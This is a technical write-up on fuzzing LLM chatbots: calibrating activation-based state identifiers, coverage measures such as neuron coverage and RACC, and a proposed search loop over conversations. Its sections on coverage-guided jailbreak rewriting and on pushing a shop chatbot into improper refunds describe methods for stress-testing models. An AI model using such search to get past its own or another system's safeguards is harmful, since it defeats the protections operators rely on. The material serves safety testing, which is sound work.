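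Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, set to always choose the most probable token. The model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a speed test on a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a popular program for running language models.

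Results can also depend on whether the software processes a conversation in one pass or adds new tokens to an existing cache. A fuzzer may well do both, because it builds the cache turn by turn in a live conversation and later restores the same conversation from its transcript. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the sampling. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removes most of the variation, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), but uses more memory.

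The simplest solution is to read the activations in a separate pass, always on the same type of hardware and with the same batch size. If a large campaign has to use several types of GPU, the identifier has to tolerate some rounding differences.

### Two hashes that tolerate rounding

Research on verifying which model a company is running shows how much tolerance a hash needs. A customer who pays a company to run an open model can't easily tell whether the company has substituted a cheaper version. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the company send a short hash of the model's activations with each reply. The customer, or someone the customer trusts, then runs the model on the same text and compares the activations with the hash.

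TOPLOC takes the last layer's activation once every 32 tokens and keeps only the 128 values largest in magnitude. Large values are more stable because the worst rounding errors occur when two numbers almost cancel, which leaves a small result. With four significant digits, for example, 1,000.4 and 1,000.1 both round to 1,000, so their difference comes out as 0 instead of 0.3. Ong and colleagues checked this on 2,000 prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by comparing the *exponent*, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size, between the original run and the rerun. At the 2,048th token, the exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values but only 91.5% of all 4,096 values.

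For 16-bit numbers, TOPLOC rejects a reply if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also compares the remaining digits of the values whose exponents match, and rejects the reply if they differ by more than 10 units on average or if the median difference is above 8. The exponents alone separated most cases:

| What changed between the two runs | Differing exponents, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | at most 20 |
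| Software for computing attention | at most 28 |
| System prompt: praise tacos in every reply | at least 67 |
| System prompt: avoid the topics of homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| System prompt: advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| Model | at least 125 |

A change in precision shows up only in the digits outside the exponent. When the company used 16-bit numbers and the checker used 32-bit ones, the average difference in those digits was at least 27,892 units, far above the limit of 256 for 32-bit checks. TOPLOC made no errors in any of these tests. Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at some of the same results, so the perfect score slightly overstates TOPLOC's accuracy, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide.

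Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use a method closer to random-hyperplane hashing. They multiply the activation a by a random matrix P, which reduces it to a few numbers, and compare two runs by the distance

d = ‖P a − P a′‖

Unlike a hyperplane code, this *fingerprint* keeps the numbers themselves, not just their signs. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a short fingerprint can detect small changes. It could detect almost perfectly, from two tokens, whether a company had compressed the model's weights to four bits. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold fails on changes this subtle.

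DiFR also shows that the amount of harmless noise depends on the model and the hardware. Karvonen and colleagues needed 0.31 bytes of fingerprint data per token to detect a compressed KV cache in the Llama model with an AUC of 0.999. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, they needed 0.28 bytes per token when both runs used the same type of GPU, but 7.25 bytes when the runs used different types. The Qwen model is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can depend on the other requests in the batch, which adds noise. The tester therefore has to recalibrate for each set of machines as well as for each model.

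The tester can make one small, deliberate change, such as compressing the cache, and treat the resulting distances as the acceptable level of noise, instead of testing every possible GPU. Karvonen and colleagues recommend this for checking providers, and it would also give a fuzzer a quick estimate of that level.

Both methods show that software can hash activations repeatably, but they are designed to detect any change in the prompt or the model. TOPLOC has to produce a different hash when someone adds a sentence about tacos to the system prompt. A fuzzer looking for improper refunds should ignore that sentence unless it makes the chatbot more likely to grant them. The rounding noise therefore sets a minimum for the fuzzer's threshold, and the right value is probably much higher.

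### Different replies and different wordings

Simply rerunning a conversation can change its state. *FIGS* (2026), a study of whether chatbots give in to users too easily, ran each scenario several times with a simulated user and compared 1,800 pairs of runs. It sorted them into four classes:

- *Convergent* pairs are the same conversation in slightly different words.
- In *surface drift*, the details or the order of the turns differ, but the chatbot's relevant behaviour doesn't.
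- In *trajectory drift*, different facts and requests come up, again with the same relevant behaviour.
- In *outcome drift*, the chatbot behaves differently, for example by holding its position in one run and abandoning it in the other.

Convergent pairs are probably in the same state, and pairs with outcome drift probably aren't. Trajectory drift is harder to judge, because a fact that made no difference during the conversation may matter later. The study attributed the divergence to the simulated user in 69% of pairs, to the chatbot in 21%, and to both in 10%. A fuzzer that replays fixed user messages avoids variation from the simulated user, the largest source, but still has to account for variation from the chatbot.

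Differences between reruns add up over several turns. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) repeated ten shopping conversations 15 times each and compared which websites the system retrieved. The Jaccard index between reruns was 0.39 at the first turn, 0.19 at the second and 0.08 at the third, though a simulated buyer also caused some of this divergence. For calibration, it is better to resample one reply at a time and keep the rest of the transcript fixed.

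Rewording can also change behaviour when the tester doesn't expect it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a simulated user challenged models' answers, using five supposedly equivalent wordings for each type of pressure. Models appeared to abandon their answers 0.9% of the time after one wording and 25% to 30% of the time after three of the others, which left out an explicit request to reconsider. Many of the replies objected to the message. For example, when the user claimed that the model's friends disagreed, the model pointed out that it had no friends. A tester who had labelled all five wordings "same state" would have calibrated the identifier on bad data.

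Rewording often has a smaller effect. *SecJev* (2026) paraphrased questions about computer security and found that models kept the same answer in 95% to 98% of cases. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) has the most useful design for a fuzzer. It asked models to choose between two options in medical cases and compared their choices across exact repeats, paraphrases that replaced 20% to 100% of the words, and versions that reversed the ethical meaning. Paraphrases changed the decision about as often as exact repeats did, and reversals changed it far more often. Without the repeats, ordinary randomness could have been mistaken for an effect of wording.

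### A calibration procedure

Nobody appears to have published a method for calibrating the states of a conversation. The following proposal extends StateAFL's calibration method, mainly by adding pairs that should be far apart.

1. Collect 50 to 100 transcripts that end at different points in a conversation, and choose the follow-up messages that define the state.
2. Replay each transcript without changing a token. Vary the batch size, the GPU and the use of the cache as much as they will vary in the campaign.
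3. Make a copy of each transcript with one user message reworded.
4. Make another copy in which the model writes one of its replies again.
5. Write a third copy that should lead to different behaviour, and change as little else as possible. For example, replace "Yes, we can count from the delivery date" with "No, we have to count from the order date".
6. Send the same follow-ups after both members of each pair from steps 3 to 5. Label the pair "same" or "different" according to the chatbot's responses, regardless of how the pair was made.
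7. Measure the distance between the activations or hashes in each pair and plot the two groups. Choose a threshold on half the transcripts and test it on the other half.

The changes in step 5 should be small because activations reflect a lot besides the state. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) found raw activations too dependent on a prompt's style to guide a fuzzer, so it compares harmful and harmless requests within the same template. If every "different" pair also differed in topic, the two groups would look well separated even if the identifier couldn't detect a concession.

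Step 6 takes the most computation. If the chance of a refund is 2% after one conversation and 60% after the other, 20 runs of each will almost certainly show the difference. To reliably distinguish 10% from 15%, the tester needs nearly 700 runs of each. The tester can reasonably calibrate using only pairs that are clearly the same or clearly different.

Testers who have the model's weights can also end the follow-up with "Answer yes or no" and read the probability of "yes" directly, which takes only one pass. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly uses token probabilities to measure nondeterminism without waiting for the text to change. But a chatbot that answers "yes" to a question about refunds won't necessarily issue a refund, so the tester should check some pairs with full replies.

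The test half should contain wordings that the tester didn't use to choose the threshold. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a classifier that sees only one fixed pair of instructions can tell them apart by any difference in wording, so the study used five wordings, training on four and testing on the one left out. Similarly, if every concession in the calibration uses the same sentence, the identifier may only be detecting that sentence.

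### A worked example

Suppose a tester uses 128-bit codes and has 100 replays, 100 pairs with the same behaviour and 100 pairs with different behaviour. The numbers below are invented. The last two columns give the error rates when the threshold is at the top of each row's range.

| Differing bits | Replays | Same behaviour | Different behaviour | False-split rate | False-merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
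| 0–4 | 100 | 22 | 1 | 78% | 1% |
| 5–8 | 0 | 31 | 3 | 47% | 4% |
| 9–12 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 23% | 12% |
| 13–16 | 0 | 13 | 14 | 10% | 26% |
| 17–20 | 0 | 7 | 21 | 3% | 47% |
| 21–24 | 0 | 3 | 25 | 0% | 72% |
| 25 or more | 0 | 0 | 28 | – | – |

The *false-split rate* is the share of same-behaviour pairs that are further apart than the threshold. At a threshold of 12, it is 13 + 7 + 3 = 23 out of 100. The *false-merge rate* is the share of different-behaviour pairs within the threshold. At the same threshold, it is 1 + 3 + 8 = 12 out of 100.

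StateAFL sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the distances between replays. That gives a threshold of at most 4 here, so the fuzzer would split at least 78% of the pairs it should match. Applying the same rule to the same-behaviour pairs gives a threshold of 16. The fuzzer then splits only 10% of those pairs, but it merges 26% of the pairs it should keep apart. Of the thresholds in the table, 12 has the lowest total error.

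But a false-merge rate of 12% may still be too high, because a fuzzer compares each new conversation with every state it has stored. If comparisons are independent and each has a 12% chance of a false merge, a conversation in a new state has a 92% chance of matching at least one of 20 stored states (1 − 0.88²⁰). At 4% per comparison, the chance is 56%. The real figures should be lower, because the tester deliberately made the calibration pairs similar, and most stored states will be less alike. False merges will still become more likely during the campaign as the fuzzer stores more states.

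False splits are less likely to build up in this way, because after the fuzzer has mistakenly given a state a second identifier, later conversations in that state can match either of two stored codes. The duplicates waste some time, but a false merge can make the fuzzer discard the only conversation that got further than the others. This favours a threshold of about 8 in the example.

The tester can check this by feeding the labelled conversations to the identifier one at a time, as in a real campaign, then counting how many IDs each true state received and how many true states share an ID. These counts are more informative than the pairwise rates because they include the effect of the growing list of stored states.

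### When the distances overlap

In the example, the two groups overlap so much that no threshold works well. The tester should first read the pairs on the wrong side of the threshold. Some may have the wrong label, perhaps because a rewording changed the behaviour in a way the follow-ups didn't detect. If the labels are right, the tester can try another layer or another fixed question. Either change only requires new passes over the existing transcripts.

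A more ambitious option is to remove the directions in which rewording moves the activations. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, start with a question, such as what the official language of France is, and collect both paraphrases and questions with a different meaning. They subtract the original question's activation from each of the others. The differences for the paraphrases form one table of variation, S_same, and the differences for the changed meanings form another, S_diff. They then look for directions v with a large value of

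λ = (vᵀ S_diff v) / (vᵀ S_same v)

The numerator of this fraction is the average squared movement along v when the meaning changes, and the denominator is the same average for paraphrases. Suppose rewording produces an average squared movement of 4 along one direction and 0.01 along another, while a concession produces 1 and 0.25. The concession moves the activation further along the first direction, but the ratio there is only 0.25, compared with 25 along the second. A hash that uses only the second direction would therefore detect the concession and mostly ignore the rewording. Dasgupta and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator because it can be close to zero in many directions when there are few paraphrases.

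The chosen directions were tested in nine language models by copying the part of one prompt's activation that lies along them into another's and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the change was 0.03 to 0.05 for paraphrases and 0.34 to 0.43 for related questions with different meanings. This is causal evidence that the directions affect the models' output.

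Using this in a fuzzer would take more work. Dasgupta and colleagues found separate directions for each group of questions and don't claim that one set works everywhere, whereas a fuzzer needs one set for the whole campaign. Their prompts were short and synthetic. Swapping the part they had removed also changed the output noticeably, so that part still contained some useful information. For a fuzzer, the two tables should come from pairs with the same *behaviour* and pairs with different *behaviour*, since a change of meaning may have no effect on refunds.

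If the groups still overlap, the fuzzer can ask follow-up questions in the uncertain cases. In the example, it could treat distances up to 8 as the same state and distances above 20 as different states, and ask follow-up questions for distances in between. This would leave 3% false splits and 4% false merges, plus any mistakes from the follow-up questions. It would also require follow-up questions for 44% of the same-behaviour pairs and 43% of the different-behaviour pairs. A fuzzer that needs this many might do better to use the answers as state labels.

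### Signs of a bad identifier

If almost every turn produces a new state, the tester should replay a stored transcript without changes. New labels on the replay mean that the threshold is below the rounding noise or that the software is processing the two runs differently. If the labels stay the same, the tester should add a turn that shouldn't matter, such as a thank-you, and confirm that the follow-ups still get the same responses. If they do, a new label suggests a false split. Unlike StateAFL, the fuzzer shouldn't raise its threshold automatically, because a run of new states early in a campaign may well be real.

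The opposite problem is that nearly every conversation gets the same label. To check for this, the tester should run the known "different" pairs and some unrelated conversations through the identifier. If even the unrelated ones match, the activations probably share a large common part. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the final activations of different prompts and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models but 0.8 in a Pythia model. These similarities correspond to angles of about 78 and 37 degrees, so without centring, the 128-bit codes for two prompts would differ in about 56 bits for Llama or Mistral but only 26 for Pythia. Conversations with the same shop about the same products would be closer still. If the unrelated conversations get different labels but the known pairs don't, the threshold is too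 high or the identifier isn't capturing the relevant information.

An identifier can also produce a sensible number of states that track the wrong feature of a conversation, such as its topic. To check for this, the tester can write two conversations about a jacket and two about a kettle, including the concession on delivery dates in one of each pair. After confirming that the concession has the same effect on refunds for both products, the tester compares the distances between the conversations. If the two jacket conversations are closer together than the two with the concession, the identifier is mostly tracking the product.

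To test whether the label depends on conversation length, the tester can insert a harmless exchange about opening hours near the start of a conversation, then a longer one, and see whether the label changes while the behaviour stays the same. Checking whether labels correlate with turn number is less conclusive, because concessions tend to come late in a conversation.

The identifier needs a separate check across languages because translation can change activations more than rewording does. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared the sparse-autoencoder features that were active in Gemma 3 27B for 300 sentences. The average Jaccard index was 0.73 for the same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic script, 0.63 for an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 for the same sentence in Serbian and Russian. For English sentences and their Russian paraphrases,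 it averaged 0.39 and peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, compared with an average of 0.13 for unrelated sentences. A threshold based only on English rewordings could therefore assign the same conversation to different states in different languages, especially if the fuzzer reads a late layer.

To test for this, the tester translates a few transcripts and sends the translated follow-ups. The correct labels may differ between languages, because a chatbot that refuses a late refund in English may grant it in Serbian, which puts the two conversations in different states.

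## Choosing what counts as new coverage

A calibrated identifier gives each conversation a state, but the fuzzer still needs a rule for which conversations to keep as seeds. AFL keeps an input that reaches a new edge in the code, which makes sense because an input can't trigger a bug in code it never reaches.

Edge coverage gives a fuzzer almost no signal when the target is a language model, because nearly the same code runs for every input. The few branches mostly depend on prompt length, batch size or whether the reply has ended. A mixture-of-experts model chooses different subnetworks for different tokens, but a reply of a few hundred tokens will probably use most of them. Edge coverage is still useful for the ordinary programs around a model, such as an agent's tools.

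Researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage in the activations. Most of these measures come from work on image classifiers, and there is much less evidence that they help find failures than there is for edge coverage.

### Measures built on neurons

In this research, a *neuron* is one of the numbers that a layer outputs. DeepXplore, a 2017 tool by Kexin Pei and colleagues, introduced *neuron coverage*:

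NC = (neurons whose value exceeds t for at least one test) / (all neurons)

Suppose a layer has four neurons and the threshold t is 0.5. One test gives the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and 0, and another gives 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. Together they cover the first two neurons, or 50% of the layer. A third test that gives 0.7, 0.6, 0 and 0 adds no coverage, although it is the first to activate both of those neurons at once.

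The threshold strongly affects how many neurons count as covered. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ran 5,000 ordinary texts through several transformers. With a threshold of 0.25, the texts covered 97% of the neurons in Llama-2 and all of those in BERT, an older and smaller model, so no later test of BERT could add coverage. With a threshold of 0.75, they covered 37% of the neurons in Llama-2 and 83% of those in BERT.

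Some variants divide each neuron's normal range into intervals and count the intervals reached, much as AFL groups its edge counts into ranges. Others count only values outside the normal range. *Neuron boundary coverage* (NBC) counts values above or below it, and *strong neuron activation coverage* (SNAC) counts only those above it. The range is supposed to come from the training data, but for a large language model the tester has to estimate it from a sample.

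*Top-k* measures use the k most active neurons in each layer. One version counts the neurons that have ever been in the top k. Another counts distinct patterns, where the pattern for an input x is

pattern(x) = (top k neurons in layer 1, top k in layer 2, …, top k in the last layer)

Patterns are too specific for a fuzzer, because one that kept every conversation with a new pattern would keep nearly all of them. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,500 ordinary questions produced 1,500 different patterns in Llama-2's attention layers, even with k set to 1. Paraphrases of 500 of those questions produced another 495 new patterns.

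*Neural coverage*, or NLC, measures how neurons vary together. For each layer, it calculates the covariance of every pair of neurons across the tests and adds up the absolute values:

NLC = Σ |E[(aᵢ − E[aᵢ]) (aⱼ − E[aⱼ])]|, summed over all pairs i, j in each layer

Here aᵢ is the value of neuron i and E is the average over all tests. NLC can detect combinations of neuron values that neuron coverage misses, but adding a test can lower the score. For example, if a neuron's values in two tests are 0 and 10, the variance is 25, and a third test with the value 6 reduces it to about 17. Ren and colleagues added thousands of inputs that made the models fail, and NLC fell in every case. A revised version ignores tests that would lower the score, but its result then depends on the order of the tests. NLC also uses a lot of memory because a layer with 4,096 neurons has a covariance matrix with about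 16.8 million entries.

TensorFuzz, which Augustus Odena and colleagues published in 2019, keeps a list of activations and treats an input as new if it is far from all of them:

x is new if minⱼ ‖a(x) − aⱼ‖ > T

a(x) is the activation for the input, the aⱼ are the stored activations and T is a distance threshold. StateAFL uses the same kind of rule to decide whether a memory snapshot starts a new state. A state identifier based on distance is therefore already a form of TensorFuzz coverage. The main differences are which activation the fuzzer reads and how the tester sets T. When Zhou and colleagues applied the measure to Gemma-2-27B, 500 paraphrases raised coverage by 31% and 500 attack prompts by 32%. The threshold was probably too low to match a question with its own paraphrase.

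### Features, states and transitions

Sparse autoencoders offer units that a tester can inspect before counting them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, define *feature activation coverage* as

FAC = (relevant features active in the tests) / (relevant features active in a large reference collection)

A feature is active if its strength exceeds a threshold at any token. A language model decides which features are relevant by reading the ten texts that most strongly activate each one. For a task about detecting toxic requests, it kept a feature that responded to questions about robbery and dropped one that responded to the word "According".

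Li and colleagues used FAC to choose training data. They found relevant features missing from a small dataset, generated examples that activated them, and fine-tuned a model on those examples. For toxicity detection, FAC correlated at 0.95 with the fine-tuned model's score. With the number of examples fixed at 200, the score still rose as the examples covered more of the missing features. This is good evidence for choosing relevant units before measuring diversity, but the study was building a varied training set, not searching for conversations that fail. The features may also depend on particular words, as Ma and colleagues found for reasoning features.

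State coverage is simpler. If S is the set of identifiers seen so far and R is the set of recorded transitions, then after turn t

the state is new if sₜ ∉ S, and the transition is new if (sₜ₋₁, sₜ) ∉ R

A conversation fuzzer can count the states it reaches but can't calculate a coverage percentage, because nobody knows how many states a model has. Counting transitions also captures the order of states, but it multiplies the identifier's mistakes. If a chatbot has 20 real states and the identifier gives each of them three labels, the fuzzer can record up to 3,600 transitions instead of 400. AFLNet had a similar problem on OpenSSH, where it recorded many extra transitions.

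### Does new coverage lead to failures?

Researchers began to question neuron coverage within two years of DeepXplore. In 2019, Yizhen Dong and colleagues reported only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and Zenan Li and colleagues warned that structural coverage could be misleading. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues asked in the title of a paper whether neuron coverage was a meaningful measure.

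Earlier tests of coverage often added inputs that made a network fail and showed that coverage rose, but almost any new input can raise coverage. Ren and colleagues therefore compared inputs that caused failures with inputs that contained harmless noise. In a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, changing "How" to "Htow" did not change the model's answer, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it. They made one set of each kind of altered text and added each set separately to the same 5,000 originals.

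Noise and failing inputs raised coverage by almost the same amount. In the decoder-only models, the type used for chatbots, noise raised NBC by 21.6 percentage points and failing inputs raised it by 22.1. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 distinguished the two best, rising 1.9 points for noise and 4.1 for failing inputs. The average difference across all measures is 0.32% in the paper's abstract, 0.28% in its results, and about 0.23 percentage points in its published table. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but the average difference is too small to help a fuzzer much.

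Coverage was better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with sets made by repeatedly making slight changes to a small sample of those texts. The measures ranked the sets correctly in 26 of 33 combinations of model and setting. When the comparison was between texts from one category and texts from two, they ranked them correctly in 30 of 33. NLC and its revised version caused three of the seven errors in the first test, and low thresholds that left little room for coverage to rise caused several of the others. Coverage can therefore help a tester notice that a set of conversations is repetitive, but it is little help in identifying which conversation is close to a failure.

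Ren and colleagues also built a simple fuzzer that made 10,000 mutants from 1,000 starting texts by swapping synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words.

| Rule for keeping a mutant | Mutants that caused an error, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 |
| New neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| New SNAC coverage | 1,801 |
| New NBC coverage | 1,815 |
| Any of the three | 2,045 |

The combined rule found 4.56 percentage points more errors than random mutation, a relative gain of 29%. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, which doesn't match any of the results. On translation and summarisation, the combined rule also lowered output quality more than random mutation did.

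A 29% gain would be useful, but coverage may not explain all of it. As the paper describes it, random mutation always starts from the original texts, while the guided fuzzer also mutates its earlier mutants. Its texts can therefore accumulate several changes, which makes errors more likely. A fairer comparison would add mutants to the queue at random. The paper also gives no running time for random mutation, so the two methods might find a similar number of errors in equal time.

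### Coverage under jailbreak prompts

Zhou and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion two years earlier. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions and measured neuron coverage at the last token of the prompt in four models. In the attention layers, adding 500 paraphrases raised coverage by 3.2% on average, compared with about 6.2% for 500 plainly harmful questions and 15.2% for 500 *jailbreak* prompts, which try to get around a model's refusals. The differences were much smaller in the feed-forward layers, and measuring at later tokens generally made them smaller in the larger models.

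The comparison with paraphrases is less strict than Ren and colleagues' comparison with noise. A paraphrase is close to a question already in the set, while a jailbreak prompt often contains long instructions or an invented scenario. Coverage might rise just as much if the same scenario contained a harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe. The largest rise, 24%, was in Pythia-12B, which has no safety training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates may explain part of the rise in such models, and the same could be true of the other models.

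Their study includes a small search guided by coverage. They began with five jailbreak prompts for Llama-2 and had GPT-4 rewrite them over five rounds. One version continued from the rewrites that raised coverage most, and the other from rewrites chosen at random. By the fifth round, the guided version had 32 successful prompts and the random version had 12.

This is the closest of these results to the proposed fuzzer, but it comes from one model and 250 prompts per method. The guided version led six to two after the first round, before either version had chosen any rewrites to continue from. That early lead must have come from chance or from a difference the paper doesn't describe, and it could have affected every later round. Repeated runs would show how much of the final gap comes from coverage.

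### RACC: measuring only what matters for safety

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that most neurons are irrelevant to safety and only add noise. Their method starts with 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set. It reads the activations in a model's middle layers and uses principal component analysis to find the 64 directions in which the harmful prompts differ most. A new prompt's score on direction j is

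fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ₀)

where h(x) is the prompt's activation, μ₀ is the average activation for the calibration set and vⱼ is the direction. RACC then calculates six kinds of coverage for a set of prompts:

| Criterion | What it counts, as a share of the total |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Directions on which at least one prompt scores above a threshold |
| Top-k feature coverage | Directions that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt |
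| Feature intensity coverage | Score ranges reached, with ten ranges per direction |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Clusters visited, out of 32 found in the calibration set |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of directions on which one prompt scores above a threshold |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Clusters with a prompt unusually far from their centre |

Pairwise coverage addresses the weakness in the four-neuron example, because it rewards a prompt for combining two directions that earlier prompts activated only separately.

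Wei and colleagues set three design principles for coverage measures. Paraphrases shouldn't raise coverage much, nor should harmless prompts, and successful jailbreaks should raise it more than other harmful prompts. To test measures against these principles, they started with a set of harmful prompts and added prompts of one kind at a time. They used three models with about seven billion parameters each and two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. The table shows the average rise in RACC's six criteria and in five neuron-level measures.

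| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Paraphrases | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

The neuron measures rose most for harmless prompts, so they would fill a fuzzer's queue with inputs that are new but irrelevant. RACC rose little for those prompts, but it was worse at separating successful jailbreaks from other harmful prompts. On Vicuna, successful jailbreaks and other harmful prompts from SorryBench raised coverage by 7.63% and 7.62%. RACC therefore seems better at detecting a harmful subject than at detecting that the model is about to comply, and fuzzing requires detecting both.

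Wei and colleagues also used coverage to pick prompts from a pool in which half were paraphrases or harmless. On SorryBench, after choosing half the batches, RACC scored 70% for finding the useful prompts, and the neuron measures scored 25%. Random selection would score about 50%, so the neuron measures did worse than chance.

These results strongly support filtering by relevance, but they don't show that RACC's directions are the best filter, because the rival measures used all the neurons. A fairer comparison would use the same 100 harmful prompts to select relevant neurons and measure the rivals' coverage only on those. Wei and colleagues used RACC to rank existing prompts. They didn't use it to guide mutation, and they didn't test it on multi-turn conversations.

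### Can known harms lead to unknown ones?

A fuzzer is most useful when it finds failures nobody thought to look for. RACC learns its directions from examples of known harms, so it may guide the search back to those harms.

One of Wei and colleagues' experiments measures this indirectly. They calibrated RACC on two categories of harm at a time and tested it on sets of 100 prompts, each covering two categories. Compared with test sets whose categories were both in the calibration set, the overall coverage score was 10% lower when one was missing and 25% lower when both were. Wei and colleagues take the drop as a sign that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. A fuzzer using RACC will therefore tend to rate conversations about harms missing from the calibration set as less interesting.

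The score didn't fall to zero, so different harms must share some directions. But all the categories came from one benchmark of openly harmful requests, and a failure like wrongly granting a refund may have little in common with any of them.

The formula shows what RACC can miss. Any activation can be split into a part along the 64 directions and a remainder:

h(x) − μ₀ = f₁(x)v₁ + … + f₆₄(x)v₆₄ + r(x)

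RACC discards the remainder, r(x). In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the remainder can vary in 4,032 independent directions. If a new kind of failure changes only the remainder, the values of all six criteria stay the same. Even cluster boundary coverage, which is meant to detect unusual prompts, measures distance only within the 64 directions that RACC keeps.

Another reason for caution is that the calibration set contains only harmful prompts. The directions therefore describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, such as whether they concern weapons or deception, and don't directly measure how they differ from harmless ones. In one case study, the prompt that raised pairwise coverage the most was a question about how the model protects user data from hackers, which most people would consider reasonable.

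A tester can reduce the first problem by applying the TensorFuzz rule to r(x). A conversation with an unusual remainder may involve something the chosen directions don't cover. Most will just have a new topic or style, so they should get only a small part of the budget.

### What if single neurons are easy to interpret?

RACC and sparse autoencoders are both based on the assumption that single neurons are hard to use because they mix unrelated concepts. If most neurons in the model under test had one clear meaning, neuron coverage would be easier to fix. A tester could look at what activates each neuron, keep the neurons related to refunds, promises or refusals, and ignore the rest. This would take less work than training an autoencoder. The tester should also treat each neuron as two units, one for high values and one for low values. The usual formula counts only values above a threshold,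 so it would miss a concept that a neuron represents with negative values.

Interpretable neurons would make it easier to choose what to measure, but they would not make novelty a better sign of failure. If a neuron responds only to soup recipes, the first recipe in a campaign would raise coverage without indicating a failure. Ren and colleagues found that harmless noise raises coverage almost as much as failing inputs do, and interpretable neurons would not change that. The tester would still have to check that the chosen neurons predict the model's later behaviour.

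### A rule for the seed queue

Ren and colleagues' fuzzer kept a mutant if any of three measures rose. This works poorly when one measure rises for almost every mutant, because almost every mutant then enters the queue regardless of the other two measures. Adding the measures into one weighted score has a similar problem, since a very unusual topic could outweigh progress towards a failure.

A better approach is to limit how many seeds each signal can add. Nobody has tested the following proposed rule on conversations. It uses the state identifier and the probability that the chatbot answers "yes" to a fixed question, such as whether the customer can return the jacket. The fuzzer puts this probability into one of five ranges: below 1%, 1–3%, 3–10%, 10–30% and above 30%. A state and a range together make a *cell*.

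1. If the conversation is a failure, save it as a finding.
2. If it reaches an empty cell, add it to the main queue. If the cell already has a seed, keep the shorter of the two.
3. If it makes a new transition between two states that have each appeared in at least five earlier conversations, add it to the main queue.
4. If none of these applies but its activation has an unusual remainder, add it to a small exploration queue. Give that queue 10% of the runs, and drop a seed after 20 mutants that reach no new cell.
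5. Discard everything else.

With 200 states, the cells can hold at most 1,000 seeds, however many conversations the fuzzer runs. The ranges also protect against false merges. If the identifier misses a concession but the chance of a refund rises from 2% to 12%, the conversation still gets its own cell. The third step allows for unexpected shortcuts, like the one AFLNet found in Live555, while preventing a newly split state from immediately filling the queue with transitions.

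Here is how the rule would treat some invented conversations with the shop's chatbot:

| What happens | State | Chance of "yes" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot agrees to count from the delivery date | New | 18% | Main queue |
| The customer rewords a complaint at greater length | Known | 2% | Discarded, because the cell has a shorter seed |
| The chatbot calls an exception fair, but the identifier misses it | Known | 12% | Main queue, because the range is new for that state |
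| The customer writes in rhyme | Known, with an unusual remainder | 2% | Exploration queue |
| The chatbot issues a refund against the shop's policy | Any | Any | Saved as a finding |

A concession may matter only several turns later, so the rule doesn't require the chance of "yes" to rise at every step. A new state in the lowest range still gets a seed. But if the main queue fills with such states and their mutants never reach a higher range, the identifier is probably tracking topics, and the tester should recalibrate it before continuing the campaign.

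## Running the search over conversations

The fuzzer can start searching once it has a state identifier and a rule for keeping seeds. Nobody appears to have published the complete loop for conversations, so the version below is a proposal. It follows AFLNet's loop but uses transcripts as seeds.

```
queue   = the starting conversations, with every turn labelled
machine = the states and transitions seen in them

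until the budget runs out:
    state  = choose a state
    seed   = choose a stored conversation that reached it
    prefix = the seed's transcript up to that point
    cache  = the model's keys and values for the prefix

    repeat 20 times:
        conversation = a copy of the prefix
        messages = mutate(the user messages that follow the prefix)

        for each message in messages:
            get the model's reply, starting from the cache
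            add the message and the reply to the conversation
            label the new state and add the transition to the machine

        if the oracle reports a failure: save it as a finding
        otherwise, if it passes the queue rule: store it as a seed

    update the chosen state's record
```

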